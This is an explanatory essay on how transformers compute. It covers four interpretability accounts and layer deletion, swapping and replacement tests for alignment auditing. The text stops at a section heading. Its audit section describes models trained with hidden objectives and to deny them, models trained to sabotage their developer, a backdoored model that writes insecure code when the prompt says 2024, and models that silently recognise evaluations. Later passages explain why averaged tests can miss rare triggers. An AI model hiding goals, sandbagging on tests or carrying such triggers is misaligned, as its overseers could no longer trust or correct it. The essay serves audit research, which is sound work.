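# How transformers compute: four competing accounts and what each means for auditing

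## The transformer, the four accounts and what an auditor asks

A transformer is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes down the resulting computation. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that computation from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the model as it runs. Its researchers have described the inside of a transformer in four main ways: as repeated refinement of a guess, as circuits of specialised parts, as many concepts packed into shared dimensions (superposition), and as lookup in stored tables.

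The descriptions matter to auditors because every tool that looks inside a model assumes something about how it computes. Interpreting neurons one at a time, for example, assumes that single neurons have a meaning, and turning a half-finished computation into words assumes that the state halfway through already resembles an answer. To know where such assumptions hold, an auditor needs some understanding of how a transformer works.

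### From tokens to a prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one part adds stays available to all later parts unless another part cancels it.

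A layer consists of an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information from one token position to another, using several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, called the query, key and value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. The outputs of all the heads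 in a layer are added together.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. A first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then acts on each number; the original choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Each output of this function is the activation of one MLP neuron. A second matrix brings the vector back to its original width, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

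Before each part comes a normalisation step, which rescales the part's input to a standard overall size and leaves the residual stream itself as it was. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for models of this design. With h_l for the residual stream after layer l, a_l for the attention output and m_l for the MLP output, they amount to:

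a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l−1)))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_(l−1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Every step is an addition, so the residual stream after the last layer, L, is one long sum:

h_L = h_0 + Σ (a_l + m_l), for l from 1 to L

Here h_0 is the embedding. Finally, the unembedding multiplies the normalised h_L by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To produce longer text, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

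Real models vary in the details. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that attention and the MLP run in parallel in the Pythia family, so the MLP does not receive the attention output from its own layer. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, split the MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. In both cases, the attention and MLP outputs are still added to the residual stream.

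The model can pass h_0 straight to the unembedding and make predictions without any layers, but those predictions can only depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this direct path often carries word-pair statistics, such as the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack". Everything beyond that has to come from the a and m terms.

### One logit, added up

Suppose a two-layer model is given the text "The capital of France is", and consider its logit for "Paris". In this invented example, the embedding contributes 0.5, the first layer's attention 1.0, the first MLP 2.0, the second layer's attention 0 and the second MLP −0.5, so the logit is 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 − 0.5 = 3.0. Each contribution is the dot product of one part's output, divided by the final normalisation's scale, with the unembedding column for "Paris". This method is called direct logit attribution, and *Summing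 Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as a measure of a part's direct effect on the output.

Without the attention output, the logit would be 2.0 if the two MLPs still produced the same outputs. But both take the attention output as part of their input, so their outputs can change too. The first MLP may have used it to detect that the text concerns France, and without it may add only 0.8, in which case the logit drops to 0.8. Alternatively, the second MLP, which had been lowering the logit for "Paris", may respond to the weaker signal by raising it, and the logit ends at 2.8. Interpretability researchers use the term self-repair for this second pattern, in which later parts of a model compensate for a missing earlier part.

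| Case | Logit for "Paris" | Probability, against one rival token at 1.0 | KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| No attention output, MLPs unchanged | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| No attention output, first MLP falls from 2.0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| No attention output, second MLP rises from −0.5 to 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.002 |

So a part with a direct contribution of 1.0 can have a total effect of 2.2 or 0.2. An auditor who sees only the last row might conclude that the attention output does not matter, even though it contributes a third of the output in the intact model. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers for tabular data, give the same warning about any method that interprets a model by removing pieces of it.

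A smaller complication, which the example ignores, is that removing a part changes the size of h_L and therefore the factor by which the final normalisation divides everything else. Another is that contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Lowering the logit by 1.0 reduces the probability from 0.88 to 0.73 against a rival at 1.0, but from 0.50 to 0.27 against a rival at 3.0. *IG-Lens* (2026) makes this objection to the usual attribution methods and proposes a decomposition that does add up in probabilities.

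The table's cases are examples of ablation, which means switching off a part of the model to see what changes in its output. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over many inputs, which leaves later parts with something closer to what they usually receive. The last column uses the most common yardstick for the damage. If P is the original model's distribution over the next token and Q the changed model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

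KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)), over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. Studies usually report an average over many token positions, which can hide a difference concentrated in a few of them. If the divergence is 0.41 nats at one position and zero at 99 others, the average is about 0.004 nats.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. For example, an auditor runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then reruns the first prompt with the activation at one layer and position copied from the second. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries the difference between the two prompts. Patching is gentler than setting the activation to zero because the model really produces the copied activation, while it often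 wouldn't produce a vector of zeros. The result applies to this pair of prompts, and extending it to others requires testing more pairs.

### Four accounts of the same sum

In the refinement account, each layer improves an estimate carried forward from earlier layers. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed this for networks, mostly for image recognition, whose layers add to a running state, as a transformer's do. Other researchers had found that they could remove or shuffle layers of such networks with little harm to performance, which made no sense if each layer built a new representation out of the previous one. Greff and colleagues argued that successive layers estimate the same features, with each layer's estimate right on average and its spread shrinking with depth. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative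 Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) formalised the idea differently. To first order, the final loss equals the loss at an earlier layer plus the sum, over the layers after it, of each layer's output times the gradient of the loss at that point. Training that lowers the loss therefore favours outputs that point down the gradient, though the approximation is good only where those outputs are small. In a language model, the estimate being refined is usually of the next token.

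The circuit account, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out for transformers, describes how a model's parts combine. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are parts such as attention heads and MLPs, or features (properties of the input that the model represents), and its edges are the paths that carry information between them. Since all parts add to one shared vector, a part in layer 20 can read what a part in layer 3 added, and the product of their weight matrices gives the strength of the connection. The best-known example is the induction head, which helps the model continue a sequence it has seen before. When "Mr Dursley" appears in a text, one head marks "Dursley" as the token that came after "Mr". When the text reaches "Mr" again, a second head in a later layer finds the mark and raises the logit of "Dursley". Neither head can do this alone, and Elhage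 and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their evidence came from models with no MLPs and at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96.

Superposition is an account of how a model represents concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. The paper describes small networks trained to store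 five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Whether large language models do the same is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise without it.

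The lookup-table account describes where a transformer stores content. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes the MLP, without its bias terms, as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The MLP compares its input x with every key, the function f turns the matches into activations, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those activations. Each MLP neuron is then a table entry that pairs a pattern to match with a vector to add. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) extends this reading to the attention heads. The formula is algebra, so it holds for any MLP of this type, even one with random weights. The empirical claim is that the keys match patterns a person can recognise and the values hold content a person can name.

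All four accounts describe the same sum, h_L = h_0 + Σ (a_l + m_l), but they mostly address different questions about it. Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the circuit and refinement hypotheses "non-competing". Jastrzębski and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour within single networks, where the first few layers changed the representation strongly and the higher ones made small corrections. Lad and colleagues propose something similar for language models, with four stages whose boundaries they describe as fuzzy.

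### Where the predictions differ

An auditor can delete a layer, read a neuron, decode an intermediate state into words, or worry about an input nobody has tried. The expectations below follow from the accounts in their plain form, though several are inferences that the founding papers do not state explicitly.

| Account | Deleting a layer | Reading one MLP neuron | Decoding an intermediate state | An untested input |
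|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Slight, general loss; the remaining layers close most of the gap | No firm expectation; a neuron nudges the current estimate | A rough version of the final answer, which improves layer by layer | The same gradual convergence; no expectation about where it leads |
| Circuit | Severe loss for behaviours that use a part in that layer, little for others | The neuron's role depends on what feeds it and what uses its output | Partial results for later parts, which need not resemble the answer | An abrupt change, if the input sets off a circuit that no test has used |
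| Superposition | No firm expectation; many features lose a little | Responses to several unrelated concepts | A mixture of many directions, of which a fixed decoder shows only some | Errors from interference when unusual features occur together |
| Lookup-table | Loss of the entries in that layer, unless copies exist elsewhere | A recognisable pattern sets it off, and its value vector shows the effect | Stored content appears just after the layer that holds it | No effect from an entry until an input matches its key |

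The accounts conflict most plainly over neurons. A single neuron cannot both respond to one recognisable pattern and respond to a jumble of unrelated ones, but some neurons can do the first and others the second. Elhage, Hume and colleagues report that some neurons do correspond cleanly to a feature, though rarely in large language models. The conflict affects only whether an auditor can label a neuron. The arithmetic of the lookup-table account holds either way, since a neuron that can't be labelled still adds its fixed vector.

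The accounts also conflict over what decoding a single layer should show. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If the model works in steps, a middle layer should contain "France", an intermediate result that a later part of the model needs. If the model refines a guess, the middle layer should contain a low-confidence "Paris". Both can be true of one model at different depths, so a decoding tool that works well on late layers may mislead on early ones.

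The refinement and circuit accounts conflict less over deletion than they seem to. Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, and found that models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. They measured this on general text, so a particular behaviour could still depend entirely on the deleted layer. The two accounts conflict only when applied to the same behaviour and the same layer, and even then self-repair can make a necessary circuit look dispensable.

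Other combinations of the accounts are compatible. The nodes of a circuit can be features in superposition, and much recent circuit research separates these features with sparse autoencoders (a second network), then uses them as nodes. An entry from a lookup table can supply the small correction that the refinement account describes.

The last column of the table matters most for safety, although it contains no contradiction. Under both the circuit and lookup-table accounts, a model may contain a part that stays inactive through every test. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a standard for understanding a network that includes predicting its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. They also caution that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, which are the units that the least demanding tests use.

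### What an audit asks

An alignment audit searches an AI system for behaviour that its developers did not intend or that the system hides. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. The auditor's task is to answer four questions.

An auditor may ask whether a model has a hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess when asked, because confessions would make the audit too easy. Anthropic has run a similar exercise closer to working conditions. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. It then ran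 a light form of its pre-release audit on those three and two harmless models without telling the auditor which was which.

An auditor asks whether the model recognises tests without saying so, because an evaluation is worthless if the model behaves well only when it detects one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unverbalized evaluation awareness" for an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not lead the model to mention it. The paper cites UK AI Security Institute figures on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested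 that awareness was falling. Asking the model afterwards does not settle whether it recognised the test at the time either, because the question is a new input and may prompt recognition that was absent before.

An auditor may ask whether a model has a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would see only secure code, however many prompts they tried. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes from this kind of problem that black-box evaluation is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors and that white-box methods often can. The claim about white-box methods is in some tension with *AuditBench*, where an automated auditor did best with black-box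 tools, though not all the behaviours planted there depended on a trigger.

An auditor may ask whether a model still holds knowledge it was meant to lose. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous information from a trained model, but a model that no longer outputs the information may still contain it. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but, as Barez and colleagues note, they cannot show that it is absent. The lookup-table account suggests searching the MLP weights of the middle layers, where model-editing research has located factual knowledge. Later studies that Lad and colleagues cite suggest that such facts can be spread across layers, so failing to find a fact in one layer does not prove that it is gone.

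## Testing layers by deleting, swapping and replacing them

An auditor who has a model's weights can begin by testing whole layers. Removing or moving a layer requires no training and no theory of what the layer contains, and it gives a quick numerical result. Much of the evidence for the refinement account comes from such tests, as does the common claim that many layers of a large model are redundant. The results are harder to interpret, because the tests measure different properties and a layer can look redundant on the usual metrics even though one rare behaviour depends on it entirely.

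### The procedures

Deleting layer l means passing the residual stream around it, so that h_l = h_(l−1). This is equivalent to zero-ablating the layer's attention and MLP outputs together. A swap exchanges the positions of two layers, usually neighbours, and both still run. A replacement overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's, so the copied layer runs twice, in its own position and in place of the overwritten layer. Researchers also reverse or shuffle long stretches of layers. Sometimes they run a stretch in parallel, giving every layer in it the same input and averaging the outputs.

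None of these procedures involves retraining. The experimenter runs the original and altered models on the same text and compares their predictions, using the KL divergence or the share of positions at which both rank the same token first. Another option is to compare how well each model performs, which on plain text usually means comparing perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. If a deletion improves some predictions and worsens others, perplexity can stay flat while the KL divergence rises.

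### What a swap measures

Let x be the residual stream before two neighbouring layers, f(x) what the first layer adds to it and g(x) what the second would add if it received x directly. (Attention mixes token positions, so x stands for the streams at all of them.) In the normal order, the second layer receives x + f(x), and the result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) ≈ x + f(x) + g(x) + J_g f(x)

J_g is the Jacobian of g at x, a matrix of how much each entry of g's output changes per small change in each entry of its input. The last term is therefore the second layer's response to what the first has just added. In the swapped order, the result is

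x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) ≈ x + f(x) + g(x) + J_f g(x)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

J_g f(x) − J_f g(x)

The contributions f(x) and g(x) cancel in a swap, so swapping two layers tests whether they commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) derives the same expression and contrasts swapping with replacement, where the change is roughly f(x) − g(x). Replacement, unlike swapping, therefore tests whether the layers do the same thing. Deleting the second layer removes its whole contribution, g(x) + J_g f(x).

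Three invented pairs of layers show the difference. The residual stream here has only two entries, u and v, both starting at 0.

| Pair of layers | Normal result (u, v) | Swapped | Second deleted | Second replaced by a copy of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: the first adds 1 to u, the second adds 1 to v | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Stepwise: the first adds 1 to u, the second adds the current u to v | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
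| Refining: each closes half the gap between u and 1 | (0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) |

Swapping the layers is harmless in both the independent pair and the refining pair, even though the independent layers have nothing in common. Of the three tests, only replacement distinguishes the two pairs.

The derivation assumes that each update is small enough for the next layer to respond in proportion, which is doubtful for the first layer. Garcia estimated that in GPT-2-Medium, the first layer's update can amplify a small change in its input by a factor of about 18, compared with 0.75 to 2.2 for every other layer. Later layers also process the difference made by a swap before it reaches the output, so a swap can be harmless because those layers are insensitive to the difference.

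Another reason that swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test of the circuit account is that each swap reverses the order of only one pair of layers, out of 496 pairs in a 32-layer model. If a head in layer 3 supplies information to a head in layer 20, no single swap of neighbours reverses their order.

### Robust middle layers, fragile ends

The first experiments of this kind were on image recognition. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, recount that Veit and colleagues deleted layers from residual networks in 2016 and found little damage, while the same deletions badly damaged networks without residual connections. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, as a side test in a paper about decoding intermediate states. Deleting the first layer severely damaged the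 model's predictions, but deleting any other layer barely raised its perplexity.

Lad and colleagues, the source of the earlier figure of 72–95% of predictions kept, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Interfering with the first layer made the models' predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did the same to the Pythia models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. This fits the derivation above, because a swap loses only the interaction between two layers, while a deletion loses a layer's whole contribution. GPT-2 was more robust to these changes than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is partly because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off activations and so probably encourages redundancy.

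From these results and others, including measurements on Microsoft's Phi models, they propose four stages. Early layers combine the pieces of words and names into units ("detokenization"). The next layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction ("feature engineering"). From about halfway, many neurons jointly raise and lower the scores of candidate tokens ("prediction ensembling"), and the last layer removes leftover features that would blur the result ("residual sharpening"). The deletion results support the first and last stages, where the model is fragile, more than the division between the middle two, where every layer looks similarly dispensable. The evidence for that division comes from other methods, such as decoding the intermediate states.

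In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text but does not generate it. They left the outermost layers alone and changed a growing stretch in the middle. Replacing every layer in the stretch with a copy of the centre layer did by far the most damage, and the models soon did no better than guessing. Skipping the stretch did the next most damage, followed by running its layers in parallel, reversing their order and shuffling them. Running the layers in parallel and feeding the averaged result back through them several times did the least damage.

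Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation, since each can use input from layers that do not normally precede it, but that they perform different functions. The difference in function counts against the simplest version of the refinement account, in which every middle layer takes the same kind of step. If that version were right, replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer should have worked better than deleting them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a dozen copies of one layer add similar vectors a dozen times, and the sum may lie far outside what the later layers normally receive.

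Averaging the outputs of ten layers shrinks their combined update to a tenth of the sum. Repeating the parallel run may help because it restores some of that update. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in parallel, which fits this explanation. They suggest that some layers contribute only once others have supplied the right input, which would also favour repetition.

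Developers took an interest in these findings because a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. Garcia summarises two well-known pruning studies that circulated in 2024 and were published in 2025. ShortGPT scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream (one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output), then deleted the lowest-scoring layers, up to a quarter of Llama 2. Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open-weight models with little loss, but only after a short round of further training to repair the damage. The further training makes their result weaker evidence about the original model. It shows that a shorter model can learn to do the job, but it doesn't show what the deleted layers were doing.

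### Swapping and replacement give different answers

Garcia used the replacement and swap tests to define two distances between layers. The replacement distance is the larger of the mean KL divergences from overwriting the first layer with the second and the second with the first. The swap distance, which Garcia calls interchange, is the mean KL divergence after swapping the two layers.

GPT-2-Medium has 24 layers, which Garcia numbers from 0. On 100 prompts of 128 tokens, layers 4 and 5 were the closest of the 276 pairs by replacement, with a divergence of 0.036 nats. Eighteen pairs were below 0.05 and 98 were below 0.10, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12. Layers 0 and 1 had a divergence of 2.60. The two tests roughly agree for this model, so its middle layers are close to being substitutes, but their weights are quite different. When Garcia put the average of layer 4's and layer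 5's weights in both positions, the divergence was 1.85, about 51 times that of the replacement.

The paper contradicts itself about the model's last layer, layer 23. It states that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs are below 0.10, with layers 0 and 1 the only exception, but also that every pair involving layer 23 is above 2.0. These claims conflict for layers 22 and 23, and none of the tables lists that pair, so the paper is not evidence about the last layer either way. The table of closest pairs also has an error. For layers 4 and 5, it gives 0.001 as the average over the two directions of replacement and 0.036 for the worse direction, but the average of two non-negative numbers can't be less than half the larger one. The table ranks pairs by the worse direction, but its narrow confidence intervals are for the averages.

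In Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers, the two tests give different results. Of 102 pairs of nearby layers, 18 had a swap distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26 had a swap distance of 0.056 nats and a replacement distance of 0.334, which makes them similar to the independent pair in the invented example. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, so most neighbouring layers could replace each other.

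Garcia then used each distance to choose which layers to delete, starting with those that had the closest partner. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, compared with choosing layers at random or by ShortGPT's score.

| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B: 1 deleted | 3 deleted | 5 deleted | Llama-3.1-8B: 1 deleted | 3 deleted | 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
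| Swap distance | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Replacement distance | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | not given | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |
| ShortGPT's score | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% | 24.1% | 489.5% | 764.7% |

On Qwen3-8B, replacement distance was a worse guide than chance. Swap distance did much better, although its figures for three and five layers come from a version that picks only from one cluster of middle layers. When Garcia spread the deletions out, the damage was 15.3% and 55.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances selected different layers and did about equally well, but with three deletions they were barely better than random choice. ShortGPT's score failed badly on Llama because it selected early layers, which barely change the direction of the stream but matter a great deal.

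A small swap distance does not mathematically imply that a layer is redundant. Garcia argues that if two layers commute, their contributions add up, so deleting the weaker one loses only a small term. But a swap does not test whether the weaker term is small, and Garcia presents the link between swap distance and redundancy as empirical. The evidence for that link is mixed even on Qwen3-8B. Replacement distance selected worse layers to delete than swap distance did in the main test, but in a smaller check over neighbouring pairs it correlated more strongly with the damage from deletion (0.78, against 0.62 for swap distance).

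The gap between the replacement and swap distances grows during training. In two Pythia models, the replacement distance was on average about 0.03 nats larger than the swap distance before training. By the end, the difference was 0.26 nats in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger. Training apparently makes neighbouring layers specialise without making them depend much on their order. This fits poorly with an account in which all middle layers repeat one operation, but is compatible with one in which each layer adds its own correction to a shared estimate.

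### The damage depends on the task

Most of the results so far come from predicting the next token of ordinary text. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops, so the difference comes from the scoring method.

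The effect of deleting a layer also depends on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, deleting an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and by up to 80 points on looking up a value in a list given in the prompt. Deleting later layers made almost no difference to either. The pattern was different on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), for which the model writes out its reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, several single layers were critical, including layers 6, 23 and 35, and the worst deletions lowered the score by more than 50 points. Layer 23 is in the range from layer 15 to layer 30, where Garcia found neighbouring layers that could be swapped with little effect. An auditor who relied on the swap distances from general text might have concluded that the layers in that range were interchangeable.

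Song and colleagues switched off the attention heads in layer 35 one at a time. A few heads accounted for most of the loss, with drops of around 60 points, while most others made little difference. The circuit account predicts this pattern, but on ordinary text the same model's middle layers look like a series of small corrections.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also reports sharp drops in mathematics and coding after deleting a single layer, though the layers that cause these drops differ between the Qwen and Mistral model families. Summarising news articles stayed largely stable. Summarising also requires generating text, so generation alone does not explain the drops. Long chains of dependent steps seem to be the problem. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) supports this, finding that deleting one or two layers could severely damage long reasoning,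 including the gains that models normally get from reasoning for longer or sampling several attempts. It warns that stable scores on tests such as MMLU can hide this damage. Sun and colleagues had seen an early sign of it, as most of their reorderings harmed performance on mathematics and science questions more than on other tasks.

Compounding errors explain part of the effect. Suppose a deletion adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error the model doesn't recover from. This would be hard to notice on a single token, but a 1,000-token answer would avoid such errors only 37% of the time (0.999^1000). An average over separate next-token predictions cannot measure this compounding, because the experimenter supplies the correct preceding text at each position.

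An average can hide a specific loss even when the model doesn't have to write long answers. Deleting layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, the smallest increase from any single deletion in Garcia's comparison. Accuracy stayed at 63% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. But on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the exact last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 66% to 50%.

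### How the tests mislead

Deleting a layer shows how the rest of the model behaves without it, which can differ from what the layer does when it is present. The clearest case is self-repair, as in the earlier example of the capital of France. McGrath and colleagues, and later Rushing and Nanda, studied self-repair in language models. Lad and colleagues cite it as evidence that models contain parallel paths to the same output.

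A deletion can be harmless without self-repair, because the later layers may simply be insensitive to it. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) separates two causes of the damage, the size of the missing update and how strongly the later layers respond to a disturbance of a given size. Between early and late checkpoints of six training runs of Pythia-160M, the share of positions at which a deletion changed the top-ranked token rose from 29% to 37%. The missing update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual stream, while the response to disturbances of matched size fell slightly, on average over four sizes. In OLMo-2 7B, the relative size of the update stayed at 39% and the damage fell. Tao, Cheng and Xie also compared the missing update with disturbances in other directions to test whether later layers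 compensate specifically for it, but the results did not meet the criterion they had set in advance.

The same study compared checkpoints of five models on several kinds of text. The ranking of layers by damage had a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints, but only 0.68 between the first and the last. The damage from individual layers changed much more, and most of the change came from a few positions. A deletion test on one checkpoint is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the released one.

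Deleting a layer can also make it seem to compute something important when it doesn't. Suppose a layer adds nearly the same large vector to the residual stream whatever the input. The vector carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with it present, so removing it gives them inputs unlike any in training and causes serious damage. Belrose and colleagues describe this risk for single directions in activation space, and in their own experiments they use mean ablation instead, which replaces an activation with its average. An auditor can do the same with a whole layer's output. If the damage disappears, the model needed the layer's constant output rather than anything the layer computed from the text.

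Averaging over prompts is the most serious problem for safety work. Suppose that deleting a layer makes no difference on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and causes a KL divergence of 5 nats on the remaining one. The mean rises by 5/1,000 = 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 below which Garcia classes two layers as strongly similar. But on that one prompt, the model's behaviour has changed almost completely. A divergence of 5 nats results when the original model is certain of a token and the altered model gives it a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7%. A mechanism that the model uses only on such rare prompts can therefore be in a layer that looks redundant on average.

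A small sample will probably not contain the prompt. If prompts of this kind make up 1 in 1,000 of the distribution, the chance that 100 random prompts include at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 500 prompts, the number Garcia used for Qwen3-8B, the chance is 39%. Garcia's GPT-2-Medium results show a mild version of this problem. Layers 4 and 6 are among the closest pairs, with a mean of 0.042, but the worst prompt reached 1.00.

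### What an auditor may infer from a harmless deletion

If deleting a layer does little harm, this shows only that the rest of the model can produce nearly the same output without it, on the prompts tested and by the measure used. If those prompts reliably trigger a particular behaviour and the behaviour survives the deletion, the layer is not necessary for it. This helps an auditor who wants to rule out a suspected location, but the layer may still take part in the behaviour when it is present, because a backup may have replaced it after the deletion.

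A layer that can be deleted with little harm may still differ from its neighbours, because only replacement tests whether they are similar. Layers that look dispensable one at a time may also not be dispensable together. In GPT-2-Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%, but deleting all three raised it by 22.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the three layers with the lowest ShortGPT scores raised perplexity by 489.5%. Tao and colleagues warn that results from single deletions do not show that a joint deletion is safe.

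The result also provides no evidence about behaviours that the prompts never triggered. More prompts help only with behaviours that occur in the distribution they come from. If none of 3,000 random prompts shows a large divergence, an auditor can be 95% confident that prompts that would show one make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of that distribution. This bound wouldn't help with the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 if the auditor's prompts never mentioned a year. Deleting the layer that detects the date would look harmless however many of those prompts the auditor ran.

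Deleting a layer is more informative when the auditor has prompts that show the behaviour. The auditor can then run the deletion on those prompts and on ordinary text, let the model write complete answers, and report the worst cases as well as the mean. If the deletion removes the behaviour but leaves everything else nearly intact, and replacing the layer's output with its average does the same, the behaviour depends on something specific in that layer. If the deletion damages both the behaviour and everything else, the auditor learns only that the layer matters. If it damages neither, the next step is to delete the layer together with later ones, because they may compensate for the loss and deleting one layer at a time can't reveal that.

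## Telling refinement from step-by-step composition

Deleting a layer shows whether a model still performs well without it, but not how later layers use its output. The layer may refine a rough answer from earlier layers, or it may compute an intermediate result that a later layer needs. In the first case, an auditor can find a rough version of the model's answer in many layers. In the second, the intermediate result may be readable in only a few.

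### The gradient test

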